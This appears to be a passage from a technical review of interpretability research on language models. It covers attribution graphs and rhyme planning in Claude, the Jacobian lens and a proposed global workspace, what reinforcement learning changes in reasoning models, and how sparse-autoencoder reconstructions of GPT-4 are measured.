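A programmer could write the procedure as two table lookups, `capital[state_of["Dallas"]]`. The program would still need tables covering everything Claude knows and a way to tell from an English sentence which tables to use. But the experiment shows how simple parts can together do more than any of them does alone. If the second lookup accepts any state, Claude can answer the question for every city it can place in a state, including cities whose names never appeared near the word "capital" in training.

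### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The team also asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected to find that Claude wrote most of this line without planning the rhyme and looked for a rhyming word only at the end, as a model that writes one token at a time could do.

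The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features helped promote that word several words later. To check that the line break mattered, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green" at one position after another. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

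The choice of "rabbit" also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude replaced "like" with a word that suited a line ending in "habit". They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a line about the moon's gentle light, Claude normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

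This counts as "planning" if the term means only that the model represents a word it will need later and chooses earlier words to suit it. The 70% measures how well an injected word controls the line, not how often Claude plans without intervention. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

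A program with a rhyming dictionary could also pick "rabbit". Writing a sensible line that leads up to it is much harder, and the graphs show only a few of the links involved, such as the one from "rabbit" to "like". These links don't give a procedure that a person could follow to write the line.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure counts any prompt from which the researchers learned something, even if they missed much of the computation, so it doesn't measure how much of the computation the graphs capture. They add that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample.

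Fixing the attention weights is a particularly serious limitation, as another of their examples shows. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for the idea of an opposite turned "small" into "large", but a crucial part of their effect seemed to come from changing where attention heads attended. The graph can't represent that change because it treats attention as given. It can show that a head delivered some information, but not why the head attended to the right position. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and they were half of the explanation of the induction circuit.

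In the same example, the team grouped 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active for all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after the team removed the less important features. So even when prompts mean the same thing and the model handles them with very similar mechanisms, a graph for one prompt is an imperfect guide to which features matter most in another.

### Planning in open models

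Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude because its weights are private, but they can look for the same mechanisms in open-weight models.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, did this with transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. The study is only partly independent, since Ameisen works at Anthropic and co-wrote the paper on Claude. It counts a model as planning only if a representation of a future word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. A model that is about to write "The capital of Texas is Austin" might represent "Austin" early, but it would not need to do so to write "is", so the second condition would not be met.

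In their simplest test, a model continues the text "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. It had features for the coming word, and these activated other features that promoted "an". Switching off the features for the coming word made the model worse at these cases. Multiplying their activity by five corrected many errors, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often failed without this change. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, so that the features for the coming word could affect the output only directly. This shows that the features for the coming word act partly through the features that promote "an".

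Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with couplets. The larger Qwen-3 models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified one in advance, but they seldom planned far ahead. There was also no sign that the rhyme influenced the words leading up to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how three families of open models complete couplets, without using transcoders. They first trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations at the line break. This worked well in the largest model of each family. They then used activation patching to test whether the models used that information. While a model completed a couplet whose first line ended in a word such as "fright", they copied in an activation from a run with a different rhyme and recorded how often the second line followed that other rhyme.

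In Google's Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break redirected up to 63% of the lines. Patching the rhyme word worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Five attention heads, most of which attended almost entirely to the rhyme word, accounted for about 90% of this transfer from the rhyme word to the line break. The estimate is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts whose individual rates ranged from 40 to 90%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. These models used the rhyme word directly, although a classifier could also find the rhyme at the line break.

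At least one other model therefore has a mechanism similar to Claude's, but models can rhyme without it. The classifiers also found a "plan" in two models that didn't use it, so being able to read information out of a network doesn't show that the network uses that information.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers have to build a new attribution graph for every prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed a more general description of where Claude keeps its intermediate results, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to a neuroscience theory that a person becomes conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), illustrates the idea by comparing deliberately planning a shopping trip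 with adjusting one's posture, which happens unnoticed. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and its claims about computation can be judged separately from that question.

The researchers' main tool, the Jacobian lens, attaches words to directions in the residual stream. Take the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, change it very slightly, and record how the stream in the final layer changes at that position and at each later one, $t'$. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this relationship. The team averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

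$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $z_{t'}$ is the final layer's stream at position $t' \ge t$.

To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

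where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the stream into a score for each token. The result is a ranking of words that the activation tends to make the model more likely to say, now or later.

Because the lens averages over many texts, it can reveal an idea that the model isn't about to put into words. In a question about how many legs a spider has, shifting the model's activations slightly towards "spider" might make "eight" more likely. Across ordinary texts, the same shift mostly makes the word "spider" more likely, so the averaged lens labels the direction "spider".

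An older method, the logit lens, omits $J_\ell$ and applies the final steps directly to the intermediate stream. It often fails in earlier layers, where the model represents things differently. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the work, compares the two lenses on a small 34-layer Gemma model given the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in the next three layers.

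### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude uses these representations by exchanging one for another. For two words with lens directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, they measure how much of each the activation contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest alone:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [\,v_s \;\; v_t\,], \quad c = V^{+}h$$

The vector $c$ holds the two amounts, $V^{+}$ is the matrix that recovers them from $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would have 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap.

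Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. They also repeated the rhyme experiment with a new couplet whose first line ends in "night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and Claude ended the line with "coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

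In a set of 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer, "8", so the researchers compared the layers at which different swaps took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, as expected if Claude finds the animal first and then the number of legs.

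The lens might still pick out only one of many equally good ways to change the concept. The researchers therefore constructed a representation of each concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged Claude's activations over prompts that implied China by different clues, then subtracted the average for all concepts. They split the result into a part that they could build from at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The first part explained only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but it had most of the effect:

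| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The part built from lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens directions held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that when the remainder had an effect, this was mostly because later layers converted it into the form the lens detects.

### Which tasks depend on the workspace

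A store of this kind is useful if many processes can read from it. Swapping France for China in different questions changed the capital, language and continent in Claude's answers accordingly. Across a wider set of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swaps. Countries worked best and number words worst, possibly because Claude handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them in directions that don't match any single token.

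Other tasks don't use the workspace even when the relevant information is there. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a broader test, removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when the range was widest. Performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing dropped well below that of Haiku 4.5, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements were almost unaffected. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Claude lost much less accuracy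 when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. They infer that writing a step down saves the model from having to hold it internally.

Claude therefore needs the workspace for some abilities, including some that people would regard as sophisticated. But the workspace accounts for less than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations, and most ordinary text prediction continues without it. The mechanisms that produce grammatical Spanish lie largely outside the workspace, and this work does not explain them.

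### Objections and an early refinement

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and published the results as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming. Nanda's team also tried to reproduce the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B. Tests with several languages and with spelling mistakes succeeded, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda says this may be because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. The earlier studies of couplets suggest that the poetry test may also have failed because this model, like its Qwen-3 predecessors, makes little use of a planned rhyme.

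In Qwen, swapping the intermediate concept in two-step questions at first seemed to work, but swapping the *answer* turned out to be more effective. Nanda's explanation is that pairs such as France and Paris have related representations, so swapping the countries also swaps part of the answer. The comparison of depths in Claude is good evidence against this explanation for Claude, but it would be risky to assume the same for an untested model.

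Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, raise another objection in the commentary, about how the researchers selected the directions. The lens picks out directions that have large effects on later words, and it would not be surprising if such directions also influenced many other parts of the network. The set could be a collection of separate mechanisms that happen to share this property, in which case "workspace" would suggest more unity than there is. Butlin and his co-authors accept that Claude has representations it can use flexibly, and they consider the evidence for a single, integrated system suggestive but inconclusive.

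The lens can also show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It does not show how concepts are related. A reader who saw "dog", "man" and "bite" in a list could not tell who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that they cannot make sense of some readings.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version of the J-lens, called the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original gives equal weight to every position in the text, although some positions contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights, which mainly discard the bad clusters. It also calculates derivatives by different rules, taken from another variant, the R-lens. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*,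 a collection of fitted lenses, these rules leave the model's own computation unchanged and give cleaner readings in early layers. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor, a result Anthropic presents as preliminary. The J++ lens still gives only a list of single tokens.

### A wiring diagram and a list of variables

Nanda distinguishes between methods that find a model's variables and methods that find its algorithms, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first group. The lens is like a debugger that displays the value of each variable while a program runs, and an attribution graph is like a trace of the instructions the program carried out for one particular input. Neither provides the equivalent of source code, from which a person could work out what the program would do with any input.

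For the question about Dallas, the graph shows what activated "Texas" and what "Texas" helped to activate. Building the graph required a transcoder with 30 million features and much labelling by hand, and the graph describes only one prompt. The lens requires one matrix per layer, and researchers can reuse these matrices on every prompt. It might show the word "Texas" in the model's middle layers for any question about the state, but it would not show which components produced or used it.

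The two methods are more convincing together. A graph for one prompt would be of little general interest if Claude represented Texas differently each time it inferred it. The swaps suggest that Claude often uses a shared format, so a component that finds a state's capital could work however the model arrived at the state. This is the best evidence so far that simple parts can combine into a more general ability. But the swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, so the format is either used less often than they suggest or harder to find.

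Neither method explains how Claude chooses the right next step. In the Dallas question, the prompt specifies the steps: find a state, then its capital. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, Opus 4.5 evaluated (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, but the expression fixes that order too. Someone proving a theorem has no such instructions and must decide which intermediate result would be useful before working it out. The researchers did find that a task can determine what enters the workspace. The number of characters in a line appears there when a question requires it, and is absent when Claude only has to decide where to break the line. They have not identified the mechanism that brings this information in.

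## What has been found inside models trained to reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which choose their own steps on hard problems and write a long chain of attempts, checks and changes of plan before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, and much of language models' improvement since then comes from this kind of training.

The usual method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward $r$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the simple version that Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, each attempt then gets a weight

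$$a = r - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over all the attempts at that problem. If one attempt in four succeeds, its weight is 0.75 and the others get −0.25. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed ones less likely, without any information about which steps helped. Developers can also train a model to imitate text that a reasoning model has written, a method known as distillation.

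Either kind of training usually starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Some researchers infer from experiments on base models and their trained versions that the base model already had the skills, and that training mainly taught it when to use them.

### Thousands of passes instead of one

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected 20 solutions to 10 hard problems from a distilled model with 14 billion parameters. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. An attribution graph covers the choice of one token. Someone could draw a graph for every token in a solution, and so know why each was likely given the text before it, without knowing which tokens the answer depended on.

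*State over Tokens* (2025) treats the written reasoning as the state of a computation, carried from one pass of the model to the next. A result written in sentence 20 is still in the text when the model writes sentence 60, unlike the unspoken intermediate steps in Claude's workspace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) point out that sampling creates further difficulties. Software picks tokens partly at random, so one problem leads to many different solutions. Each pick is also a discrete step, so the derivatives used to build an attribution graph can't pass through it.

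Bogdan and Macar's team therefore studied whole sentences. To test a sentence $S$, they let the model finish the solution 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. From the second group they kept only the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning, $T$, in its place. The importance of $S$ is the distance between the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T)\ \|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

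One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 becomes 110, which has three digits, and each of the other 6s becomes four digits. The model was at first heading towards 20, which counts four binary digits for every 6. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, it set out to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of finishing with the right answer rose sharply. Making it answer immediately after that sentence would not have revealed the rise, because it had not yet done the calculation.

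Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt changed the answer more than sentences that did calculations. The team also found "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, typically plans and checks. Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. However, the sentences these heads attended to only loosely matched the influential ones (correlation 0.22), and a sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets. The heads may be part of how a plan influences later steps, but they don't explain why the model wrote sentence 13.

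### Steering a base model

The best-known evidence that base models already have the skills comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort about 430,000 sentences by reasoning models into categories, and found that 10 to 20 categories were enough. For each category, they trained a steering vector, a direction added to the base model's residual stream as it writes, to make the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model had written in sentences of that category. They also trained one general vector on random stretches of reasoning text.

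In the combined system, the base model writes the solution and the reasoning model processes the same text. When the reasoning model's activations indicate a category, such as checking a result, software adds the matching vector to the base model. Neither model's weights change. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the results were:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
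|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distilled from R1 | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled from R1 | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled from R1 | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled from R1 | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B, trained by reinforcement learning | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

People usually quote the last row, where the system steered only 12% of the tokens. Steering recovered least for Llama, which had by far the most to gain. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that their vectors are less clean in small models. Distillation may also have taught Llama things it didn't know. On GSM8K, the easier set of school problems, steering recovered 56% of Llama's gap, but the larger Qwen models already scored above 90% and had little left to recover.

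The steered model also depends more on the reasoning model than the phrase "base model plus 15 vectors" suggests. The reasoning model determines which vector to use and when. The software then tries each vector at several strengths and over several stretches of text, and keeps the token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore influences the choice of words as well as the timing.

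Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors can't hold the answers to hundreds of problems. That is true of the vectors, but the sequence of choices among them can carry enough information to specify an answer. If the system steers 60 tokens of a 500-token solution, choosing one of 15 vectors each time could convey $60 \times \log_2 15 \approx 234$ bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. Nothing suggests that the system passes answers along this way, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule out that steering helps with the content of a solution.

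Their own ablations on the best pair also weaken the case for emphasizing timing. With only the general vector, the base model scored 76.8%. With the general vector and randomly chosen categories, it scored 77.8%, and the full system scored 84.4%. So about two-thirds of the 21-point improvement came from a general push towards writing like a reasoning model, without choosing the right category at the right moment.

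*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, in which the reasoning model writes a few of the tokens in the base model's answer. In Qwen3-0.6B, the base and reasoning models disagreed markedly on about 8% of tokens, mostly where the model had to choose a plan. Letting the reasoning model choose a small number of these tokens recovered much of its advantage over the base model, and the combination sometimes outperformed the reasoning model. This shows that the base model can carry out a good plan, at least with some help, but the plan came from the reasoning model.

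### A direction that triggers backtracking

Reasoning models often stop, write "Wait", and try something else. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this habit in Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it. They ran the *base* model on text by the reasoning model and recorded its activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each change of course, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The steering vector is a difference of averages:

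$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{overall}}$$

Adding $v$ to the reasoning model at layer 10 made it backtrack far more often. A vector taken from the reasoning model's own activations had about as strong an effect and pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.74). The vector $v$ seems to represent something more abstract than the word "wait", because it did not work by directly raising that word's score.

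Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore represents something relevant, perhaps a kind of doubt about the last step, but does not connect it to backtracking. Training apparently built that connection. This fits the claim that training reuses what the base model already has, but it also means that "learning when" can involve new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues did get reasoning behaviour from base models, using vectors optimised for that purpose.

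Ward and Lin's team call their result an existence proof and don't claim to have explained backtracking. The direction was often active when the model didn't backtrack and sometimes inactive when it did. Even random noise made "Wait" somewhat more common.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Sinii and colleagues froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added at one layer. When added at the last layer, the vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training on six mathematics benchmarks. No later layer processes the vector there, so it can only raise or lower the scores of tokens, and its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". Putting "To" at the end of the prompt instead raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In a Llama model the favoured word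 was "Step", and the last-layer vector closed much less of the gap.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, searched for the best opening by taking those a base model was most likely to write and keeping the one after which its answers to the same problem agreed most often. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this was a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Starting every answer that way raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

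Reinforcement learning had made both models much more likely to start in these ways. Given the same preceding text, the predictions of the trained and untrained models differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that. Answers that began with "Okay" were longer, but length doesn't explain the gain, since some other openings led to answers twice as long that scored worse than answers with no fixed opening.

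Features inside a small model tell a similar story. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from 13 stages of training, so that each feature kept its meaning throughout. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the features that grew were mostly for arithmetic symbols, step breaks and the marks around formulas. Adding them to the original model recovered around 80% of the improvement by the team's summary, but the measure matters:

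| | Original model | Original plus features | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Required format, whether or not correct | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Accuracy changed only modestly when the team ignored format, so most of the early gain came from putting answers where the grading program could find them. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the mathematics. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) likewise finds that small models trained on noughts and crosses got better at using features of the prompt but did not develop strategic reasoning.

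The weights need not change much either. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, gave each weight matrix $W$ in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model one small addition:

$$W'x = Wx + b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

The vector $a$ detects one direction in the input, and the addition writes $b$ when that direction is present. Together, the 448 additions have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. After training on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, they recovered 73 to 90% of the gain from retraining all the weights. The 73% comes from the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest. The original model solved 7 of them, the model with the additions solved 15, and the fully retrained model solved 18. A thousand solutions are too few to teach much mathematics, so this is good evidence that the model already had most of what it needed.

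The effect of the additions is less clear. A language model judged 22% of the detectors to have one clear meaning, such as the word "Wait". But the researchers had to amplify them to more than 50 times their normal strength to get a noticeable effect, and called the result inconclusive.

The evidence about attention heads is mixed. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that joined a model's circuits during training. Training on reasoning text to imitate it added many lasting heads, while reinforcement learning added a few and dropped some of them again as the reward fluctuated. With such heads removed, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model solved one fewer problem out of 30 on the same 2024 contest. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%, so that model clearly did not depend on them for these problems. One reason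 may be that the researchers identified the circuits by comparing openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine". Heads that make one opening more likely than another may have little to do with the thousands of tokens that follow.

### Locating a switch and explaining a skill

A switch is anything that makes a model start or stop using an ability, such as a vector that makes it check its work. Explaining the ability itself would mean showing how the model finds a mistake once it has started checking. Nearly all of this work locates switches. Sinii and colleagues explain most of what one of their vectors does. In the Qwen model, the last-layer vector mainly raises the score of an opening word, and adding this word to the prompt would give about three-quarters of the same gain. They also traced a vector from one layer earlier through a single attention head's value path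 and the feed-forward block. The receiver heads partly explain how plans reach later sentences. None of these studies identifies the procedure a model uses to find an error or choose a plan.

Du and colleagues came closest to distinguishing a skill from the mechanism that turns it on. They found that removing a small set of arithmetic-reasoning features greatly reduced accuracy, while removing formatting or random features had little effect. But adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain. A fixed vector apparently can't supply a computation that has to develop along with the text, even though a function vector can make a model name capitals.

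Even if training teaches only "when", the gain can be larger than that description suggests. Du and colleagues took 29 school problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token and got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. These were fairly easy cases, since it had a 23.5% chance of success on a single try. On a long proof, a model can be capable of every step and still almost never finish. If the proof needs 50 good choices in a row, a model that makes each one with probability 0.8 succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, while one that makes each with probability 0.99 succeeds 60% of the time.

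So choosing the steps is a large part of the ability. In the steering experiments, the reasoning model chooses the steps, and the researchers read its choices from its activations but do not explain how it makes them.

### How the base model came by the skills

If the skills existed before reinforcement learning, explaining them requires examining earlier training. Wang and Dravid's team could do this for Olmo because its training data are public. Late in the base model's training, developers had added synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay".

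The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of that data and repeated this stage of training. When they made the new model begin its answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of MATH500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. The new model still solved 38.3% when it began with "Okay", probably because even earlier training had established that word's effect. When they also edited the data so that "Okay" introduced questions, the model responded to it by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. In another experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", and the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as the usual one.

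These experiments explain the switch unusually well. The word works because of the text that followed it in training, and almost any other word would have worked in its place. The experiments also show that a "base" model may have been trained on a lot of text resembling what a reasoning model writes. Wang and Dravid's team found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and suggest that models may differ in this way because the reasoning-related text in their training data was structured differently. That could also be why steering helped the same model so little on MATH500.

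No one has yet explained how a network learns from such examples to solve new problems, the skill that the switch turns on. The experiments also cover only models of up to 32 billion parameters and mostly use problems with short answers. Wang and colleagues caution that longer, multi-stage training may add abilities that no opening can bring out, and the models that now prove research theorems may depend on such abilities.

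## How much of GPT-4 survives when its activations are replaced by features

Circuit research starts with a chosen behaviour, so it can't show how much of a model's overall ability it explains. Another kind of experiment uses ordinary text of every sort. Researchers rebuild part of the model's internal state from features, substitute it for the original, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. If the features contain everything that matters, the predictions should stay the same.

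The best-known experiment of this kind used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on the model's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. From an activation $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

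The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, and the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ adds up the directions of the remaining features. The vector $b$ is a learned offset. Training on 40 billion tokens minimized the difference between the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and $x$, without specifying which concepts the features should represent. One of the resulting features responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Others respond to a single concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

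The team then ran GPT-4 with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$. The paper reports a loss "corresponding to 10% of the pretraining compute of GPT-4", meaning that the patched GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model of the same family trained with a tenth of the compute would.

### Loss recovered

Earlier studies had mostly reported a different number, the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

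Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{replaced}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than zeros scores 0%.

The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on this measure. Gao and colleagues put that figure in a footnote because they thought the measure made poor explanations look good. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers have computed, which makes the model so bad that almost any reconstruction is a huge improvement.

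An invented example shows how two such different numbers can describe one experiment. Suppose that a model trained with a fraction $C$ of the full compute has the loss

$$L(C) = 0.4 + 1.6\,C^{-0.05}$$

where 0.4 is the part that no amount of compute can remove. At full compute the loss is 2.0. At a tenth of the compute, the second term rises to $1.6 \times 10^{0.05} \approx 1.795$ and the loss to 2.195. If the patched model has this loss, and ablation gives a loss of 10, the loss recovered is

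$$\frac{10 - 2.195}{10 - 2} = 97.6\%$$

even though the patch has cost the equivalent of nine-tenths of the compute. Worse patches also get high scores:

| Equivalent share of the compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.000 | 100% |
| A tenth | 2.195 | 97.6% |
| A hundredth | 2.414 | 94.8% |
| A thousandth | 2.660 | 91.7% |
| A millionth | 3.592 | 80.1% |

The score also depends on the value used for ablation. If researchers set the activation to its average instead of zero, and the loss rose only to 5, the patch in the second row would score 93.5% with the same features.

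The compute measure doesn't have this problem, but people can easily overestimate the damage from it, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the example, the last nine-tenths of the compute reduces the loss by 0.195, so without it the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability. A model like that would still handle most ordinary text well. But that difference in loss also includes everything the larger model can do that the smaller one can't, and an average over all tokens doesn't show which abilities the patched model has lost.

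### One layer, 64 tokens

The team replaced GPT-4's residual stream with a reconstruction from features at only one depth. All the layers before and after it ran as usual, with their weights unexplained, so the 10% is not the share of GPT-4 that the features explain. Replacing the stream at many depths would probably do more damage, because the errors from each reconstruction would carry into the next.

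The autoencoder also processed passages of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. They found that tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the stream carries more features by then, so the result might have been worse on longer texts. A long argument or proof does not fit in 64 tokens, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether the features preserve what a model needs for one.

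### What the missing part may be

A larger autoencoder would capture more. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, suggests that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. But size may not be the only obstacle. In the version of the paper that Gao and colleagues published in 2025, the best fit for the reconstruction error is

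$$\text{error} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is now the compute spent on the autoencoder, as a fraction of what GPT-4's own training took. An error of 1 means that the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation. The second term shrinks as $C$ grows, but the first does not, so if the trend continued, about 9% of the variance would remain unexplained at any size.

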